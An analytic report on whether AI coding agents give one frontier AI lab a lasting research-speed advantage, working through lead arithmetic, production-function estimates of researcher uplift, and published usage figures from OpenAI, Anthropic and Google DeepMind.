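# Whether AI-assisted coding gives one AI lab a lasting research speed advantage

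## What would count as a lasting research speed advantage?

AI labs (companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) use their own models to do research. Their staff give work to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. A lab can use a new model this way weeks or months before anyone outside gets access. During that time, the lab with the best model has a research tool that no rival can buy. It is unclear whether this makes one lab's research faster than its rivals' for long enough to matter, and the answer depends a good deal on what "faster" and "long enough" mean.

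OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on X that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026), in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead*, reprints the post and takes it as a sign that the leading labs work for a while with capabilities that everyone else gets later.

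A model's private-use period is the time between a lab's staff starting to use it and outsiders getting access. Astra's seems to have been short. OpenAI's researchers sharply increased their spending on agents in late July, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that they had just got access to Astra. If so, they had it for perhaps six weeks before outsiders did.

Sottiaux runs the product that Astra powers, and he gave no measurements. The plans he mentioned were for things to ship, not for research. He also didn't know what staff at Anthropic or Google were doing with their own unreleased models in those weeks. For the advantage to last, Astra would need to have sped up OpenAI's research more than those models sped up research at rival labs, and some of that gain would have to continue after Astra's release. It could continue if OpenAI's staff had already moved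 on to something better. There is a hint that they had, because Liberty notes that on 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and credited it to a next-generation model well beyond Astra. The gain could also continue if the habits and software that people built up around Astra kept helping after everyone had the model.

### What researchers do, and what agents do for them

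AI labs improve their models through a repeated cycle of research steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its own researchers use agents, describes this cycle. The lab designs an improvement and writes an evaluation to judge whether it helps. It then builds the infrastructure to test the idea at scale and watches for bugs and misbehaviour while the test runs. If the idea succeeds, the lab merges it into the training run of a main model. A failure at any step can delay the whole cycle.

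Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the same work into smaller tasks. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole job with little or no human involvement. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement.

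OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these phases. In January 2026, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, and agents were doing noticeably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output. People set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up.

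Agents' success also varies across the tasks they take on. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November, in which agents finished on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In OpenAI's September account, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful longer tasks, those of four to eight hours.

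By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents run, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. OpenAI adds up the hours that agents run and divides by eight, as Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea counts for a full day.

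Researcher uplift is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. Research speed-up is how many times faster the whole lab progresses because of AI, after accounting for limits such as compute. If a researcher sets up three experiments in the time one used to take, her uplift on that work is 3. But if the experiments then wait in a queue for chips, the lab as a whole may progress only 1.3 times faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times more productive. A lasting research speed advantage has to be an advantage in research speed-up, because a lab could lead its rivals in uplift for years and gain little from it.

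### How to measure progress

Six terms recur in any attempt to say how fast a lab is moving. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model | 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations |
| Experiment compute | The computing power a lab spends on testing ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving customers | A lab has 500,000 chips; 100,000 train its next model and 250,000 serve customers, which leaves 150,000, or enough for 100 tests of 1,500 chips each |
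| Algorithmic progress | Improvement in methods and data that gives the same performance for less training compute | A result that took 9 × 10^26 operations in January takes 3 × 10^26 in December, a threefold gain |
| Compute multiplier | The factor by which an improved method cuts the training compute needed for a given performance | Better data selection reaches with 8 × 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26, a multiplier of 1.25 |
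| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers a lab has found | 10^26 operations with multipliers of 1.25, 2 and 1.2 count as 3 × 10^26 |
| Capability index | A single score that merges many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A lab climbs from 150 to 162 in a year, a point a month; a rival at 156 is six months behind at that rate |

A lab can raise its effective compute by buying chips or by finding multipliers. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Coding agents mostly affect the search for multipliers. A lab that doubles its training compute and a lab that finds a multiplier of 2 both double their effective compute, so their progress can look identical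 on a capability index. A fast-rising score is therefore not by itself evidence that AI tools are speeding up research.

Forecasters use effective compute as a common measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) ask how much of it a lab needs before its AI reaches a given level of skill. One such level is the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

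The search for multipliers uses experiment compute, which labs can reassign quickly. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on a private model can evidently reduce the head start it gives a lab.

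### Being ahead, moving faster and staying faster

A lead is how far one lab is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at a stated rate. It doesn't show which lab is moving faster today, and a lab that is faster today may not be faster next year. People often treat evidence for a lead, a current speed advantage, or a lasting speed advantage as evidence for the other two.

If lab A does research 1.3 times as fast as lab B, then in a year it makes 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 months of progress measured at B's speed, so it gains 3.6 months on B. In general, the gain is (s − 1) × t, where s is A's speed divided by B's and t is the number of months A sustains that ratio. It matters whose speed the gain is measured at, because A would make the same progress in about 2.8 months.

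| Case | A's lead after one year | A's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| A starts 3 months ahead; both move at the same speed | 3 months | 3 months |
| They start level; A runs at 1.3 times B's speed for six weeks, then both move at the same speed | 0.45 months | 0.45 months |
| They start level; A runs at 1.3 times B's speed throughout | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| A starts 3 months behind; it runs at 1.3 times B's speed throughout | 0.6 months | 4.2 months |

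A lab can stay ahead for years without a speed advantage, as in the first row. In the last row, lab A is faster from the first day, but anyone comparing the labs' models would rank it second for ten months.

The second row roughly matches the Astra case, if Astra made OpenAI 1.3 times as fast as its rivals for six weeks and they then caught up in speed. That would leave OpenAI about two weeks ahead. To gain a six-month lead in those six weeks, OpenAI would have had to move five times as fast as its rivals. Sottiaux's six months described the schedule for some products, though the remark is easy to misread as a claim about OpenAI's lead.

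A lab's speed advantage depends on its pace relative to its rivals, who use AI too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That compares Anthropic only with its own past. If a rival that used to move at the same pace has also doubled its speed, Anthropic gains nothing on it. If the rival has sped up 1.6 times, Anthropic is now 1.25 times as fast and gains three months on it each year.

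How long the speedup lasts matters just as much. Suppose a lab releases two models a year and works at 1.3 times its rival's speed only during the six weeks before each release, when only its own staff can use the new model. It gains 0.9 months on its rival each year. It would gain 3.6 months only if its staff always had a better model than the rival's staff. A fair test of whether the advantage is lasting is whether the lab is still faster once its rival has the model that made it faster.

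How large a lead must be to matter depends on what the labs are trying to reach. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after its September account. If B would take eighteen months to reach a goal, A, working 1.3 times as fast, would take just under fourteen and finish about four months before B. If A's extra speed lasted only six weeks, it would finish about two weeks before B.

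### Three positions on whether it lasts

The first is that the lead compounds. A lab with a better private model finds improvements sooner, builds its next model sooner and pulls further ahead. Liberty raises the possibility that the gap reproduces itself if each unreleased model helps to build the next before competitors catch up with the last. Mink also thinks that early access and large budgets for running agents could compound, but notes that OpenAI's figures don't measure its lead over anyone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, so it implies a growing gap only if rivals do not accelerate in the same way.

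The opposing view is that the lead diffuses, meaning that the lab's methods or abilities spread to its rivals. Rivals can buy access to the model, hire its makers, read what the lab publishes, steal its secrets, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Support for this view is scattered and often comes from people who also take compounding seriously. Liberty observes that AI techniques can spread much faster than chip manufacturing know-how. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system. Anthropic evidently worries about leakage too. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could accelerate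 other developers.

A third position holds that compute matters more than tools. On this view, agents can produce unlimited ideas and code, but a lab still needs chips to test the ideas and train the final model, so the lab with the most compute wins even if another has a better agent. OpenAI partly agrees. It calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and it acknowledges that its record number of experiments per researcher in August came after a large increase in available compute. If this position is right, labs' spending on compute would be the main thing to track. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If those rates held, Anthropic's spending would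 rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's.

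## How much does faster coding speed up AI research?

Whether compute matters more than tools depends partly on how much faster coding speeds up a lab's research. The usual starting point is a figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged on average 8 times as much code per day as they did in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so the comparison holds for that whole period, although the article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

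Favaro and Clark think the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for quality. Even if every line were as good as before, researchers wouldn't get 8 times as much research done, because they also have to read, think, design experiments and wait for results.

### From code to progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what 8 times as much code would imply. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree. He defines researcher uplift strictly, so an uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful to a lab as having every researcher do everything, including meetings, 3 times as fast.

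To get from code to uplift, Kwa uses a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of each input. The simplest common one is the Cobb–Douglas function. It raises each input to a power, with powers that add up to 1, and multiplies the results:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. A 1% increase in code raises research output by about β%. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job. Under these assumptions, producing 8 times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

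Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. For this step Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of algorithmic progress = (uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If experiment compute stays the same, the research speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

Kwa compares this 1.77 with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of its overall pace of progress. But Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly enlarge. With those weights, overall progress is 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51 times as fast. Kwa thinks an uplift of about 3.5 would double overall progress, but by Greenblatt's full calculation, doubling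 it would take an uplift of about 5.3.

These steps shrink differences between labs too. Suppose lab A's engineers write 16 times as much code as they did before AI, and lab B's write 8 times as much.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 16 | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 4 | 2.83 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2.14 | 1.77 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.76 | 1.51 |

If the two labs are otherwise alike, lab A does research only 1.16 times as fast as lab B, even though its coding speedup is twice as large. Over a year, it would gain about two months on lab B.

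### Whether code can replace other work

The Cobb–Douglas function assumes a fixed answer to how easily one kind of work can replace another. The CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function lets us set how easily with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. This number is 0 for things like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and very large for close substitutes like butter and margarine. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

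Code might replace other work. For example, a researcher who can easily build ten versions of an idea may spend less time choosing which one to build. Nobody knows the right σ for AI research, so Kwa tried a range. For each value, he calculated how much code output per hour of coding must have risen for total code output to rise eightfold.

| σ | Coding speed per hour, relative to before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
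|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because the 8-fold increase in code output already reflects how researchers rearranged their time. If code is a poor replacement, researchers stop coding once they have enough and turn to whatever is holding them up. They must then be coding extremely fast to produce 8 times the code in the little time they still spend on it, and the hours they save go into other work. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold increase in coding speed is enough to explain the 8-fold increase in output.

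The choice of σ matters little here partly by luck. To a first approximation, σ has no effect on the answer when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the factor of 8 here. If output had risen by a factor of 100, the choice of σ would matter a great deal.

The argument also relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa points out that if σ were 0 and coding had taken half of researchers' time, they would have had no reason to more than double their code output. He concludes that code must be replacing other work to some degree. A sceptic could accept the same arithmetic and conclude instead that researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need. Uplift could then be no more than 2, however much code they merged, and algorithmic progress would be at most 1.46 times as fast.

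### How much of the new code counts

Kwa's main calculation counts a new line of code the same as an old one. He gives several reasons to doubt this, including that AI uses more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who had tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate sketchy, but if it holds for Anthropic's code, the eightfold increase in lines is a real increase of about 4.4 times (8 / 1.83).

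AI probably also helps less with high-stakes code, where people have to be careful, than with low-stakes code. In one version of his model, Kwa assumes that if agents make low-stakes coding 27 times as fast, they make high-stakes coding only 3 times as fast. This lowers uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. When he also includes wordiness, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, and algorithmic progress is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

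Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Such code has some value, but it adds much less to research than the same amount of ordinary code. If an agent makes a job 25 times quicker and a researcher still thinks it worth doing, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. If half of the remaining 4.4-fold output had no research value, uplift would be about 1.5 and algorithmic progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

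Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times the baseline in the next quarter. Kwa thinks most of that rise is real, because AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025 and newer models aren't much wordier than older ones. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. He also notes that if non-coding work went 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

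I would put more weight on the discounts than Kwa does for one further reason.

The count covers code from across Anthropic, whose engineers also build products. Code for a new app feature may win customers without speeding up research.

### What happened at ordinary software firms

Code has to go through review and testing before anyone can use it, and the best evidence on those steps comes from outside the labs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that track their engineers' work on Jellyfish, an analytics platform. The records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, finished tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

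After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, saved 20% more changes and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. Earlier AI assistants, which only suggest code, had much smaller effects. But the number of tasks and projects the firms completed rose only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had simply become bigger.

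Code review held up much of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Anthropic has had the same problem and describes human review as a new bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

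These results allow a rough check on Kwa's first step. If engineers spend half their time coding, 30% more code means 14% more output under his formula, which is slightly more than the data allow. If they spend 40%, it means 11% more output, which fits. So the square-root rule is not far off for ordinary firms, but it may overestimate the gain slightly. An AI lab could do better because its staff use agents more heavily and have newer models, or worse because a lab that merges 8 times as much code has far more to review than a firm that merges 30% more.

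### Felt speed and measured speed

The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is to assign AI use at random. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the study is still a reason to be wary of developers' own estimates of their speed.

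A February update from METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these gains are small and could be zero.

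METR concludes that the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimate, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the study, but the data are only weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Time spent on tasks was also hard to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

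The design therefore stopped working, and the remaining evidence is mostly judgement. In an exploratory analysis, also from February, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the staff were between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks with AI. The value of their work probably rose by less, because some of the tasks were ones that nobody would have done by hand.

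Surveys give a similar spread. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

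Greenblatt thinks the productivity uplift from Mythos Preview was much lower than 4-fold, and his low-confidence guess is about 1.55. Part of the difficulty is that "4 times as productive" can mean several things. It might mean that last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI, even if much of that work was unimportant. It might also mean that AI is as good as having 4 times as many staff, or as having the same staff work 4 times as fast. Faster staff are worth much more than extra staff, because large teams spend effort on coordination. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true 4-fold uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which would be a serious advantage over a rival without AI. An uplift of 1.55 would make progress only 1.18 times as fast, which would be a modest advantage.

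### Whether researchers can replace chips

The calculations so far use Greenblatt's exponents, which assume that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas earlier and learn more from small tests, but they still have to run experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments was the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

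Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that they did, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are highly substitutable.

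They then changed one assumption. As models grow, a test that is informative about the newest model needs more compute, so research progress may depend on the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that compute and labor are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

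So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are thin. They consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job adverts and salary websites. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every lab in every year. This matters most in the version with near-frontier experiments, where it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that labs assign teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

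Greenblatt leans towards something like Cobb–Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30 times. A historical argument supports him. Labs have vastly more compute than they had a few years ago. If a shortage of compute held research back then, and labour can't replace compute, labour should be the scarce input by now and adding more should speed up research enormously. The reply is that experiments have grown along with the models, so compute is still scarce.

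The table shows the pace of algorithmic progress relative to a lab without AI. It keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, holds compute fixed, and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 10 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, total compute) | 1.92 | 5.07 | no limit |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.77 | 3.55 | no limit |
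| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an uplift of 2.83, the disputed elasticity determines whether the speed-up is substantial or somewhat smaller, unless the elasticity is very close to 0. At an uplift of 10, the speed-up depends almost entirely on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, a lab whose researchers work 10 times as fast is barely ahead of one whose researchers work 2.83 times as fast, so a much better coding agent would give a lab almost no lead. Additional chips would help both labs far more than a better agent would.

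The speed-up also depends on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these turn an uplift of 2.83 into a speed-up of 1.37 and 2.07 respectively. Kwa also notes that compute triples every year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 1.6, nearly as much as his estimate of the total effect of coding agents so far.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

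Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. She supposes that AI caused the doubling and asks how much faster the researchers must be working.

If training runs grow no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from compute multipliers, so labs must find them more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Labour therefore has an exponent of 0.5, so its uplift must be the square of the speed-up in finding multipliers, or 4 to 9 times.

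That would be enough to double the pace at first. But faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so each new multiplier takes more work to find. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to do the extra work. Cotra thinks the uplift needed to maintain the doubled pace may rise to about 10 after several months, though she calls this very uncertain. She notes that this is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported from internal models.

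Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the rate of progress range from about 3.5, Kwa's figure, to 40. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 is close to Cotra's starting range because he uses similar weights and leaves out the loss of easy ideas. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic estimated in the spring that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40 if the staff poll was right. Greenblatt finds that hard to believe and thinks an uplift of 40 would much more than double the rate of progress.

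The backward calculation also challenges the view that compute is a hard limit. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. With Greenblatt's weights, this requires an uplift of about 3.7 if the elasticity is 1 and about 15 if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.3, no uplift is large enough. Anyone who accepts the 1.7-fold estimate must therefore reject strong complementarity, or argue that compute has a smaller weight or that agents have made each experiment more useful.

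Kwa's uplift of 2.83 for the second quarter and Cotra's of 10 for the autumn are hard to reconcile if agents help only with coding. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 10 from coding alone would require 100 times the baseline code output. If code output had stayed at 8 times the baseline, all other research work would have to go 12.5 times as fast to reach 10. The explanation could be a mixture of more code and faster work elsewhere, since code output has risen and the models have improved since the spring.

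There is some evidence that agents help with more than code. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Cotra's figure is right, agents must have become much better at this kind of judgement since that test, or much faster at the routine work around it. A lab could then get ahead of its rivals in research without merging more code than they do.

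## Do some labs gain more from coding agents than others?

Some labs probably gain more than others, because labs differ in how good their models are, how much computing power they can spare for agents, and what they let agents do. It is much harder to tell which lab gains most. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published figures in 2026 on how their staff use AI, but each lab chose its own measures, and most of these track how much people use agents rather than how much research gets done.

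### OpenAI

OpenAI has given the most detail on how much it uses agents. Its mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday includes agents that other agents started, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November account. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

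Spending rose faster than running time. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The October rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. Use is very uneven. In August, one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, and by the autumn the heaviest users had reached $23,000, as Udinmwen reports.

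Between August and October, median spending roughly quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. Researchers may have moved to models with higher list prices, which would raise recorded spending even if agents did no more work. Ordinary researchers may also have started to catch up with the heavy users, which would raise the median more than the average.

Task success is a more relevant measure. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

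The mix of tasks could greatly affect an agent's overall success rate. Suppose researchers gave an agent only checks on training runs, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and complex inference code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. The same agent would succeed 41% of the time if checks made up 30% of the tasks, and 63% of the time if they made up 70%. For its September figures, OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents may well do worse on those tasks.

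OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, someone who prefers 60 people with agents to 100 without them must expect agents to make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. The true figure could be lower, because a smaller team can drop its least useful work first. It could also be higher if respondents assumed they would still have older agents without the trade.

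In interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents have started to contribute to the search for compute multipliers as well as to the coding that supports it.

### Google DeepMind

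In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved this code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that both percentages concern Google's own code and that surveys of other firms measure different things. In one such survey, by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

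Google's 75% figure covers the whole company, so it includes code for products unrelated to training Gemini. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research has guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's own AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

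Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, sounded more optimistic in November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects this with a faster launch schedule. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget, and that they choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they control. Kavukcuoglu added that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, is still far away.

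These accounts can both be true. AI could speed up debugging and testing enough to bring releases forward without much reducing the total time it takes to turn an idea into a better model. The lab may also have changed how it works between the two statements. It also had reason to downplay AI's effect on research speed in a safety report, to reassure readers, and to emphasize it in an interview, to make its progress look more impressive.

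Release dates are weak evidence of whether some labs gain more from coding agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in its evaluation *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. A lab can launch several models after a gap that long without doing research any faster.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, includes an index of AI-led work, the company's attempt to measure how much of its research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July, and sorted them into a tree with 378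 categories at its lowest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on Epoch AI's scale.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. The index weights tasks by the human time they take. Its obvious weakness is that Claude rates its own work, and an outside rater might give lower ratings.

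Even with perfect ratings, we couldn't calculate uplift from the index, because two labs could report the same 26% of work as AI-led and gain very different amounts. Suppose the weights reflect how long tasks took before AI, and people still do them in the same proportions. Suppose also that AI-led work now needs a tenth of the human time it used to, and that the 10% of work with little or no AI is no faster. People and Claude collaborate on the remaining 64%. If collaboration makes that work 1.25 times as fast, researcher uplift is 1.57. If it makes it 4 times as fast, uplift is 3.5.

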